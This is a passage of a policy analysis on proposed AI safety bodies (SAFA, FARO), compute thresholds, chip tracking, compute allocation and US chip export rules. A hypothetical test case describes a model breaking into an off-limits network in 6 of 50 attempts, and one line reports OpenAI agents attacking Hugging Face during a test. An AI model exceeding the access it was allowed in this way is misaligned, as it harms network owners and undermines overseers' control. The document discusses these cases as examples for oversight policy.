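Google wants a board of independent directors and industry representatives but doesn't give the proportions. Hassabis told Axios that most members should be independent, and he would like them to include winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. Thomas thinks sound judgement and experience of challenging companies matter more than scientific eminence. He would have independent members outnumber industry members by two or three, and a new independent member would need majority support from both groups. This should keep out people whom the industry distrusts as well as people it controls,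 though it also lets the industry veto candidates who would oversee it.

A majority of public members can also weaken even if its size stays the same. Nguyen and colleagues report concerns about "composition drift", in which public members' conflicts of interest change over time and draw the board away from public priorities.

The body would need a lot of money. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year, so a hundred of them would cost about $100 million a year, not including rented compute for testing. Congress doesn't let civil servants earn that much, which is probably the best practical argument for a private body. Hassabis expects the industry to provide most of the funding. If only a few labs paid, however, each could threaten to withdraw its funding.

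Thomas proposes reducing that leverage by charging compute suppliers a percentage of spending on compute, within limits set by Congress. The suppliers would pass the cost on to all their customers, and the charge would not determine who gets compute. Nguyen and colleagues would go further and keep all industry money out of the writing of standards. The labs could instead pay for shared testing tools under multi-year agreements that also guaranteed access to their models, including unreleased ones.

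### From an American rule to an international one

Altman's forum would include several governments, whereas Google and Hassabis both start with an American rule. Google hopes the United States will sign reciprocity agreements with other governments, which would then automatically accept any model FARO had verified. This could allow FARO to "set the global benchmark". Hassabis is less specific and hopes the American body will help other countries agree on shared standards.

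A mandatory American test would have some effect abroad even without an agreement, because foreign developers would have to pass it to reach American customers. Kahn compares this to medicines, where regulators in many countries rely heavily on US Food and Drug Administration decisions. But a government that builds a model for its own armed forces doesn't need American customers, so it could ignore the test.

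Foreign developers would also have little say in the rules. Thomas would require them to comply but give them no votes or board seats, partly because foreign nationals couldn't get the security clearances needed for the most sensitive tests. He notes that foreign companies already list their shares on American exchanges under rules they didn't write. For the long run, he prefers a version of Google's reciprocity, in which each country tests its own companies' models and accepts other countries' approvals. The United States would then have to trust Chinese tests of Chinese models or leave China out.

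### How the plan lost its supervisor

Hassabis wanted the body to be operating before the end of 2026, and for a few weeks that looked possible. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea, and Altman called it "thoughtful". David Sacks, who usually opposes technology regulation, preferred it to direct government control of frontier AI. Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped develop a similar proposal and that the White House was reviewing it. The new regulator would have answered to the SEC, which has experience supervising private regulators but lacks the expertise to test a model for biological threats.

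The White House drafted an executive order, and then the effort stalled. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) attributes this to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who had both questioned new AI regulation. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. Both explanations could be right, since Huang informally advises Trump. In mid-September, Huang called recent warnings about AI "irresponsible" and thanked Trump over the phone for "seeing through" them, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*.

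The White House then told the three labs to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved, 李 reports. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that they were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. 李 and Stan both rely on that report, which cites unnamed people familiar with the matter. OpenAI had already confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body modelled on FINRA, but SAFA's name, timetable and design come from the unnamed sources. By early December there was no public sign of a launch.

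### What SAFA would do

According to 李, SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, specify how labs should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. Accrediting auditors may be the most useful of these jobs, because a lab can currently choose an outside evaluator without anyone checking that the evaluator is competent.

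The working group hadn't decided whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members thought CAISI, the Commerce Department office that already does some of this testing, might not have the resources for increasingly complex tests. CAISI has also been unstable. Its director resigned in July after about three months, and the administration had replaced its first choice for the post because he once worked for Anthropic. A private tester might be more stable, but two bodies testing the same model could reach different results, and nobody has said whose would prevail.

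The group discussed well-known people for the senior posts, including Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who led the White House science office under President Biden. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluation organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The group hadn't approached everyone on the list. Christiano's two roles suggest that it may be hard to find experts with no ties to the companies or the government.

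SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine which models need assessment. The sources expected Meta and many open-source developers to fall outside the first round, though they could be included later if their models became capable enough. This would make SAFA easier to start, but it would leave out developers who publish their models' weights, and those developers' mistakes are the hardest to undo. Some rivals distrust the project, and the head of the Canadian company Cohere has accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel".

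### What FINRA has that SAFA would lack

| Feature | FINRA | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for brokerages | Undecided; no law compels anyone to join |
| Money | Fees from member firms | No details; presumably the founding companies |
| Board | 12 public governors and 10 from industry | No details; names under discussion for senior posts |
| Approval of rules | SEC approves them and can change them | No government approval |
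| Force of rules | Bind members by law | Bind only companies that agree to them |
| Penalties | Fines and expulsion | No details |
| Appeals | To the SEC, then a federal court | No details |
| If the body fails to act | SEC can change the rules or enforce the law itself | No supervisor to step in |

SAFA could fill some of these gaps with contracts. Its members could promise to delay any model that failed a test, pay a penalty if they didn't, and accept an arbitrator's decision. A court could enforce these contracts, but only against companies that had signed them, and a member could presumably leave before its next release. Even the three founders don't always accept the same commitments. OpenAI and Anthropic signed a declaration in Paris that promises some independent testing, but Google did not, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and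 security*.

Competition law makes strong contracts risky, just as it complicates Amodei's plan for pacing. Thomas wants Congress to create an exception for cooperation on safety. Until then, he suggests, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement between developers that would be exempt from liability. The government could also limit its AI purchases to companies that meet standards approved by CAISI. Either would need help from the administration that let the supervised version stall.

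One possible advantage of losing the supervisor is that SAFA would be less exposed to party politics. The president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so any federal supervisor is likely to follow the politics of the party in power. Thomas would keep the supervisor but protect the private board by giving its members staggered terms of more than four years and letting only the board remove them. This seems better than having no supervisor, because political interference is a risk, whereas weak enforcement under SAFA looks close to certain.

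### A model that fails its test

Suppose a lab called Lakeside submits a model, Heron, 30 days before its planned release. The testers ask Heron to look for weaknesses in a practice computer network. In 6 of 50 attempts, it breaks into a neighbouring network that the instructions put off limits. The standard allows only one such break-in. Lakeside objects that the instructions were ambiguous.

The first case is a supervised body with Hassabis's mandatory tests and the enforcement process that Thomas recommends. Heron can't go on sale in the United States until it passes. The staff try to settle the dispute by having Lakeside retrain the model and the testers repeat the 50 attempts with clearer instructions. If Heron fails again and Lakeside still objects, the body holds a formal hearing. Lakeside can appeal to the board, then to the government supervisor, and then to a federal court. If Lakeside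 released Heron anyway, the supervisor could suspend the model and impose a substantial fine.

This process suits brokers better than AI models. FINRA mostly punishes firms for what they have already done, and a brokerage can usually keep trading while it contests a fine. Heron would earn nothing from American customers during an appeal, and rival models might overtake it within several months. Lakeside would therefore have a strong reason to fix the model quickly, and the testers would come under heavy pressure to pass a borderline case.

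If Lakeside isn't a member of SAFA, SAFA may never see Heron. If it is a member, an outside tester reports the six break-ins, and Lakeside can retrain the model as before. But Lakeside could also release Heron on schedule, and no reported feature of SAFA would stop it. SAFA might publish the result or expel Lakeside, if its rules allowed either. Banks and other cautious customers might then avoid Heron, which could change Lakeside's mind. But if Heron were much better than its competitors, many customers would probably still buy it.

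The US government could still impose export controls, as it did against Anthropic in June. Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating the release of its models, with no established procedure. Evidence from SAFA might better inform such decisions, but SAFA has no reported duty to share what it finds. Export controls would also come too late if Lakeside had already published Heron's weights.

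Both versions could also miss dangers that arise before release. Lakeside might have used Heron internally for months before the 30 days began. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a check shortly before release would have come too late. Thomas would require models to pass safety tests before a developer used them internally, whereas Hassabis ties his review to release.

### The arrangements already in place

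Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had earlier founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that also works on safety and common standards. Google suggests that FARO could base some rules on the Forum's guidelines. SAFA might go further than the Forum by testing models itself, if the working group decides that it should. 李 reports that one person who had worked with the Forum doubted that another organisation would solve much, because companies and policymakers sometimes respond to fears about risk by setting up a new body.

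The federal government already offers a voluntary review. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after the White House abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in May, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). The White House opens the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all described the order as an important step.

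Under the resulting framework, companies can submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before release, according to Goryachev's (2026) blog post *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*. The government promises to protect their intellectual property. The framework is very similar to the first phase of Hassabis's plan, with the government running the tests. It lacks the plan's mandatory phase, and SAFA couldn't provide one.

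On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Meta and Nvidia signed even though their chief executives had opposed a new regulator, perhaps because the Accord leaves each company in charge of its own checks. The White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

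A White House task force on AI adopted its charter in October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. Its members met the companies on 3 December and set dates for carrying out the Accord, which CNA (2026) reported:

- By 31 December 2026, the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. They would also announce a process for internal controls, including controls to ensure that models don't get into computer systems in unexpected ways.
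- By 31 January 2027, they committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls. An independent committee of each company's board would "aim" to meet by the same date to review compliance.

These dates make the Accord more concrete than SAFA, but each company will choose and pay its own auditor, and the standards due in January are internal. Six auditors could therefore approve six different sets of controls. SAFA's plan to accredit auditors and write common standards would help prevent this. But on the reported timetable, SAFA would start at about the time the companies were due to have hired their auditors, and it could not make Meta, Nvidia or xAI replace an auditor that fell short of its standards.

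## How could an international body allocate or limit computing power?

An international body could start limiting compute with thresholds, reports from cloud companies and a register of chips, all of which already exist or nearly do. But it would rely on the companies' own records. Checking those records in a country that wanted to cheat would probably require controls built into the chips, and the strongest of these are years away. Allocating compute is technically easier, but only for a body that controls the chip supply, and no international body does. The detailed plans for such a body come from researchers rather than frontier labs, and most would give the labs much less freedom than they have now.

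### A threshold that triggers duties

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a developer takes on extra duties. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer that crosses it must assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents.

Researchers who want an international treaty generally favour lower thresholds. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found proposed thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. By Belfield's estimates, even the highest would cover GPT-4, and the lowest would cover GPT-2, a model from 2019. Some proposals add a second threshold, above which only a joint international lab could train a model. One of these would also ban all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

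The developer knows how much compute a training run used, and the cloud company that rents out the chips can make a good estimate. Regulators know much less, and Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that those in the EU, the United States and Britain have no independent technical way to check the figures developers report. A compute threshold therefore helps regulators choose which models to examine first, but they can't use it to tell whether a model is dangerous or whether a developer has declared every large run.

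### Why a fixed threshold loses its meaning

Better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less compute. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every year. A model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 5 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years. A government that set its threshold at 10²⁶ to cover that model would miss an equally capable one trained a year later.

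Developers can also improve a model after training by spending more compute when they run it. The model can reason for longer, or write many answers and pick the best. Writing 100 answers to each question takes about 100 times as much inference compute but doesn't change the training total. Two models on the same side of a threshold could therefore differ a lot in what they can do for a user.

Distillation is another way around a threshold. A developer trains a large "teacher" model above the threshold, never releases it, and uses its outputs to train a smaller model below the threshold. This is a good reason to apply the rule to training as well as release, since it would then still cover the teacher. Fine-tuning is harder to regulate because it typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute, and too many people do it for a regulator to keep track.

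An international body could revise its compute threshold once a year or even every few months, but researchers disagree about the direction. Belfield expects the threshold to rise so that it continues to cover only a few frontier systems. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, want to lower it as algorithms improve. Raising the threshold lets some dangerous models through, while lowering it catches more small developers. The same trade-off applies to Hassabis's benchmarks. A threshold is safer as a first filter followed by tests of the model's abilities, which is how Scholefield and colleagues use it.

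### What cloud companies already know

Cloud companies charge by use, so they already record how many chips a customer rents and for how long, how the chips are connected, and how much power they draw. Ansari considers these records usable today. Researchers have used such data to train software that distinguishes AI training from other work with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. However, nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who try to disguise their work.

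Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold much of this data, but each knows only about its own customers. A developer could therefore split a training run between several providers and keep each part below the reporting threshold. BLOOM, an open language model, took about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train, and Ansari cites a RAND analysis in which a developer hides a run of that size as 58 separate runs of 10²² FLOP. Catching this requires combining the providers' records, which a public body could do more easily than the providers could, since competition law limits what rivals may tell each other about their customers.

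"Know your customer" rules, which banks already follow, would help by requiring cloud companies to establish who is renting their chips and why. CFG would extend these rules to anyone who owns a large cluster. Owners would report what each user planned to do with the cluster and whether they were handing any part of it to a country outside the scheme. The consortium would publish a yearly count of the world's compute.

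Reports work less well when a developer owns its chips. Google trains its models in its own data centres, so the regulator would have no separate data-centre owner to ask. Electricity use and heat can reveal a large data centre but not what its chips are computing, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm.

Belfield describes a spot check that could fill part of this gap. An auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips that the owner has declared idle. If a chip doesn't solve the puzzle in time, it may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use without learning what it is computing, which should make companies less worried about their trade secrets.

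All of this assumes that frontier training happens in a few big data centres. Startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents, using ordinary internet connections. It isn't clear whether this method can keep up with the frontier, but if it does, reports from individual data centres will be much less informative.

### A register of chips

A chip register would record each advanced AI chip from manufacture to disposal. Belfield thinks that reports from six companies would be enough to start one: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. TSMC knows how many chips it makes, Nvidia knows who first buys its chips, and the others know what they hold. Later, each chip could carry its own identification number. If a chip went missing, the last registered holder would be responsible, which would give every company in the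 chain a reason to check its buyers.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 5% of a company's registered chips were missing, an inspector who tried to locate 60 registered chips, chosen at random, would find at least one missing about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). This supports Belfield's view that random audits would probably be enough, at least for large-scale smuggling. The audits wouldn't find a secret data centre whose chips had never been registered.

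The six companies also leave a serious gap because none of them is Chinese. Chips from Huawei, which now sells more than a quarter of the AI chips in China, would be missing. A register of owners would also provide little information about OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of their compute. To learn who was using the chips, the body would have to match the register with the cloud companies' records.

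### Controls built into the chip

Chips could also help verify their own locations. A trusted server sends a chip a cryptographic challenge that only that chip can answer, then times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 300 kilometres away. A slow reply proves less, since the network may be busy. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers could run such checks for under $1 million over several years.

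American chip companies have given mixed accounts of whether tracking chips is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman, says Nvidia staff privately told him that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to requests for comment. Foster isn't neutral, because he cosponsors the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks, but his account of the engineering fits Ansari's.

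The Act may not require much tracking in practice. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* lists location verification among its provisions, while ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the version a House committee passed in March didn't force companies to install tracking technology. Both reports could be right, because the bill as drafted would accept inspections or a company's own statement in place of signals from the chip. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders agreed in December to attach the Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed.

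Measuring how much a chip computes is much harder than locating the chip. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for its operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and a chip's owner can reach them through the firmware. One proposed replacement would spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block would hold an allowance of computation that runs down with use and can be topped up only with a signed digital licence. When the allowance ran out, the block would stop its part of the chip from working. Ten thousand such blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100, but they would be hard to secure against an owner with physical access to the chip.

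Ansari sorts 20 mechanisms into four levels of readiness:

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, inspections, export controls |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Customer identity checks, chip registers, location checks in software |
| Requires research and development | Plausible, but without working prototypes | Tamper-resistant operation counters, proof of how a developer trained a model, off-switches |
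| Speculative | A concept with no clear way to build it | Training runs that start only when several governments approve |

A treaty between rivals would depend most on the mechanisms in the third row. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop these mechanisms, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips to be in use. On that estimate, a programme that began today would be ready between about 2032 and 2035. By then China may make far more of its own chips, and chip companies outside the scheme would have no reason to include the mechanisms.

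The chips may not need perfect security. A company that wants to avoid a licence fee will mostly look for software weaknesses, and chip designers can fix many of those. A government laboratory could open a chip and rewire it, but doing this to thousands of chips would be far too expensive. Ansari therefore recommends designs that leave evidence of tampering for inspectors to find, as seals do on nuclear material. A government that plants a flaw at the factory is a greater danger, because every chip in the production run would have it.

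Off-switches also create a political problem, because whoever renews the licences could shut down another country's AI industry. The IAEA has no comparable power over any country's reactors. Requiring a majority of governments to agree might reassure importing countries, but nobody has worked out in detail how this would operate.

### What the designs ask of companies

Under Belfield's proposal, national regulators would require notice of large training runs and, later, approve them. An International AI Agency would certify the regulators, and a Secure Chips Agreement would bind its members to withhold large quantities of the newest chips from uncertified countries. The threat works because AI chips become outdated quickly, so a country can't protect itself for long by stockpiling them.

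Under this agreement, companies would mostly keep records, report transfers and submit to audits, while governments decided who could buy chips. Only five chip-producing countries would have to take part at first: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield concedes that the agreement could resemble the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in dividing countries into those that may have a technology and those that may not. Large chip importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent this division. He wrote in 2024 that China was years, if not decades, from supplying its own chips, but Huawei's growth makes that assumption riskier today.

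His fourth institution comes closest to allocating compute. The United States, its allies and the leading companies would jointly build a cluster for frontier training. It would follow the F-35 fighter programme, in which countries that contribute more get more of the technology, and get it earlier. If a trial went well, chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the project first, and perhaps eventually only to the project. Older chips would pass to licensed public or private users as the project moved to the next generation.

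Labs could join the project and profit from it, build smaller models on their own, or adapt the project's models. Belfield expects the US government to make the main decisions, so labs would be consulted partners at best. He thinks they would keep some influence because they could leave. That seems doubtful once the project has exclusive rights to the newest chips, since a lab that left would give up frontier development. Belfield rates the project above a purely private or national one for legitimacy and safety but below both for feasibility, and he acknowledges that it might reduce the number of frontier projects from about four to one.

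Under Hausenloy and colleagues' proposal for a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), one highly secure international facility would be the only place in the world where anyone could develop advanced AI. Member states would ban training runs elsewhere above a compute threshold, and cloud companies would have to block them. The suggested threshold is 10²⁴ FLOP, a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4. Frontier labs would lose their main business, but developers of specialised systems, such as those that read medical scans, could carry on. All member countries would share the benefits.

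Hausenloy and colleagues don't address whether governments would agree to this. The suggested threshold is also far below the compute used to train models that are already public. Belfield puts Meta's Llama 3 at 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, forty times the threshold. Meta published the weights, so a ban on new training runs would come too late to keep models that large from becoming public.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty under which national AI safety institutes would set and revise a compute threshold and test models above it during development. Labs could continue unless an institute judged the risk unacceptable, in which case the government would have to make the developer pause. The treaty would ideally cover military models, and it would need both the United States and China. It has no exemption for an international lab, so a project like MAGIC would face the same tests as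 other developers.

Companies would have no vote on the threshold, but the institutes could ask them for a safety case, a structured argument that a model's risks stay below an agreed level. This is the most practical plan for limiting frontier development because it starts from testing that already happens. Its weak point is the decision to pause. Britain's institute has said that its evaluations can't certify a model as safe, so an order to stop would rest partly on judgement, and a government might well ignore an order that affected its own leading lab.

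*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving some countries more compute instead of limiting anyone's. It is addressed to "bridge powers", which have researchers, data and some chips but can't afford a frontier programme alone. It estimates that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the EU 5%. These shares are rough because the clusters counted contain only about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, less than a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate of the world total at the end of 2025.

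Members of the proposed partnership would contribute money, chips, data or staff, and could receive proportional rights to the resulting models. Domestic companies would license the models and build products on them, so their role would be closer to that of customers than governors. The blueprint projects that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion by 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the cluster for it will cost about $21 billion, amounts that several rich countries could afford together.

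The partnership would still have far fewer chips than the American companies. The EU plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were using nearly 4 million H100-equivalents between them at the end of 2025. Abecassis and colleagues accept this and hope to make up the difference with better algorithms and a focus on reliability. The partnership would be easier to start than the other plans because it wouldn't need permission from the US or Chinese government. But it would run mostly on American chips, so the US government could still hold it back.

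### Sharing out a million chips

None of these plans includes a full formula for dividing chips between labs. Suppose an international body has a million new chips to distribute. Four labs, A, B, C and D, together already own a million chips of the same kind, split 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. The table shows how many new chips each lab would get under four rules, with its resulting share of all two million chips in brackets.

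| Rule | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C | Lab D | Newcomers and countries without compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past holdings | 500,000 (50%) | 300,000 (30%) | 150,000 (15%) | 50,000 (5%) | 0 |
| Equal shares | 250,000 (37.5%) | 250,000 (27.5%) | 250,000 (20%) | 250,000 (15%) | 0 |
| Auction | 600,000 (55%) | 250,000 (27.5%) | 50,000 (10%) | 100,000 (7.5%) | 0 |
| 20% reserve, the rest by past holdings | 400,000 (45%) | 240,000 (27%) | 120,000 (13.5%) | 40,000 (4.5%) | 200,000 (10%) |

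Allocating by past holdings suits lab A, because no rival can catch up. This rule also causes the least disruption, since a lab with many customers needs many chips just to keep serving them. Airports often allocate take-off slots to airlines in a similar way. But if labs knew the rule was coming, they would buy every chip they could beforehand.

Equal shares help D the most. It would get five times as many chips as it would if shares were based on past holdings, while A would get half as many. A would have a reason to split itself into two companies and claim two shares, so the body would need to check closely who owned whom.

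An auction's result depends on the bids, which are invented here. The body opens at $30,000 a chip, and the labs ask for 1.4 million chips in total. It raises the price to $40,000, at which point they want exactly a million. Lab A buys the most because it has the most money. Lab D does better than it would if chips were allocated by past holdings, because a rich investor backs it, and Lab C drops out of most of the bidding. The auction raises $40 billion, which the body could spend on compute for poorer countries.

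The auction also shows how much the other rules subsidize the labs. If the body sold chips at $30,000 when the labs would have paid $40,000, A would save $5 billion under the past-holdings rule and D $500 million, so the largest lab would get the largest subsidy.

With the reserve, newcomers and countries without compute get a tenth of all the chips instead of none. Every lab, even a small one like D, gets a fifth less than it would have received under past holdings. The number of chips D gets depends much more on how the body divides the other 800,000. If it shared those equally, D would get 200,000 instead of 40,000.

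The newcomers may not have enough spare power to run their chips. If the 200,000 chips in the reserve were H100s, which draw up to 700 watts each, they would need up to 140 megawatts, before counting the rest of the servers, cooling and networking. A country short of power could rent its chips to A instead. It might prefer the money, but A would still end up with the computing power, so the body would have to decide whether to allow this.

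The labs would also disagree about which rule to adopt. A and B would get larger shares if compute were allocated by past holdings than if it were divided equally, and C and D would get smaller ones. With one vote each, the labs would be deadlocked, but if votes were proportional to existing chips, A and B would have 80% of the votes.

Every rule in the table depends on the labs being unable to buy chips elsewhere. If Nvidia could sell lab A another 500,000 chips outside the scheme, A would end up with more new chips under equal shares than the past-holdings rule would have given it.

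## Who decides today where advanced chips go?

Governments decide who may buy advanced chips, and companies choose among the permitted buyers. The US government has the most say because American companies design most AI chips and American law applies to those chips abroad. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have set fixed terms for this arrangement, with caps on chips for most countries and a lot of discretion for approved cloud companies. The US government never enforced the rule. It relies instead on licences, negotiated deals and a coalition of friendly governments, none of which guarantees any country a set number of chips.

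### Where the chips are

In October 2025 the United States had about 1,079,000 H100-equivalents, China had 231,000, and the other six G7 members had 79,000 combined, according to Epoch AI data that Abecassis and colleagues use. The American total was almost 14 times the total for those six countries.

Epoch lists known AI clusters by the country where they are located. The list is far from complete, so each country's share is more useful than the totals, but even the shares could mislead if some countries' clusters are harder to find. China's may well be, because its companies have good reason not to disclose chips that the United States doesn't want them to have. Counting by location also leaves any chips that Chinese companies rent abroad out of China's share.

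A data centre that Microsoft owns in Ireland counts as Irish by location, but Microsoft decides who uses it and has to obey American law. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own most of the world's AI compute, so how compute is spread among countries outside China depends heavily on where these five companies choose to build.

### How a chip licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of AI chips. A seller calculates a chip's total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly its peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The strictest controls start at a TPP of 4,800, or lower for chips with high performance relative to their area. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000.

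The seller then checks where the chip is going, who is buying it, and where the buyer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters. Before November 2026, sellers needed a licence to ship to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). They also needed one to supply companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo, wherever those companies operated. A Chinese company couldn't avoid the controls by ordering through a subsidiary in another country, at least if the seller discovered the connection.

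BIS reviews applications with other departments, including Defense, State and Energy. Depending on the destination, it may presume approval, presume refusal, or judge each case on its merits.

American law also covers many chips that never enter the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS can require a licence for goods that a foreign factory makes with American technology. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, but Nvidia still needs a BIS licence to send its most advanced ones from there to Shanghai.

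A licence requirement gives the government a veto over a sale. BIS can use it to stop Nvidia from supplying a data centre in Thailand, but not to make Nvidia supply one.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

A week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to control chip quantities as well. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence for advanced chips going anywhere in the world, with exceptions. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the aim was that "the world's AI runs on American rails".

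BIS sorted countries into three tiers. Companies from 18 close partners, including Britain, Canada, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, could keep buying chips without a licence if they certified that they would meet certain conditions. China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo, along with Macau, faced a presumption of refusal. BIS limited how much compute could go to all other countries, including Brazil, India, Israel, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

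Buyers in this middle tier could get chips in several ways. The table gives the limits in H100s, using an estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) that 12 million TPP is about 750 H100s.

| Route to chips in a middle-tier country | Limit | Rough number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders by one buyer | 26.9 million TPP a year | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences, for all buyers in the country together | 790 million TPP up to the end of 2027 | 49,000 |
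| An approved national operator | 633 million TPP in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027, in each country | 40,000, rising to 317,000 |
| An approved operator from the United States or a close partner | 7% of the company's own compute in any one middle-tier country, and 25% in all of them | Depends on the company |

BIS could double a country's allocation of 790 million TPP if that country's government promised to protect the chips in line with American security interests. BIS set the allowances for national operators so that these operators would stay about a year, or one generation of models, behind the largest training clusters.

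To get chips as an approved operator, a company had to apply and meet conditions set by the government. Its server rooms could have no windows, and guards had to patrol at all hours unless the site had an intrusion alarm that brought a response within 15 minutes. The company also had to account for its chips twice a year and remove advanced Chinese chips from its supply chain, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

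### One company with a million chips

Suppose an approved American cloud company owned a million identical chips. (The limits applied to total TPP, so a company with a mixture of chips couldn't simply count them.) At least 500,000 had to stay in the United States. At most 250,000 could go to countries outside the group of close partners, with no more than 70,000 in any one of those countries. Some plans the company might have considered:

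| Plan | United States | Close partners | Middle-tier countries | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Build one huge site abroad | 500,000 | 500,000, all in Norway | 0 | Yes |
| Spread out | 500,000 | 250,000 | 70,000 each in Brazil, India and the UAE; 40,000 in Kenya | Yes |
| Concentrate on India | 700,000 | 200,000 | 100,000, all in India | No, because 10% is in one country |

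These limits were all maximums, and BIS reserved no chips for India, Brazil or Kenya. The company could have used its whole foreign allowance in Norway, as in the second plan, and sent nothing to those three countries. To use its full 250,000 outside the close partners, it would have had to build in at least four countries, because three at 70,000 each come to only 210,000. Governments would have competed for those sites by offering cheap power, land and tax breaks, and the company would have chosen where to build.

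The US government kept a veto over the company's choices. The company had to give 180 days' notice before sending chips to a new data centre. BIS could also attach conditions when the company entered a new country, or require a licence for moving chips between countries.

Percentage limits also favoured big companies. A company with 200,000 chips could have put only 7% of them, or 14,000, in India, and would then have had to add about 13 chips elsewhere for every extra chip there. By the estimates in the first section, Google had roughly 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so it could have put about 280,000 in India by itself. All the Indian buyers who relied on ordinary licences would have shared about 49,000 until the end of 2027.

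India could have relied less on Google by having its own national operators. By 2027, one such operator could have held more than 280,000 H100s, but only if it met the security requirements and India had an agreement with the United States. Indian customers could also have kept using American models over the internet, without having the chips in India, because BIS put no new restrictions on such access.

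### From national caps to checks on customers

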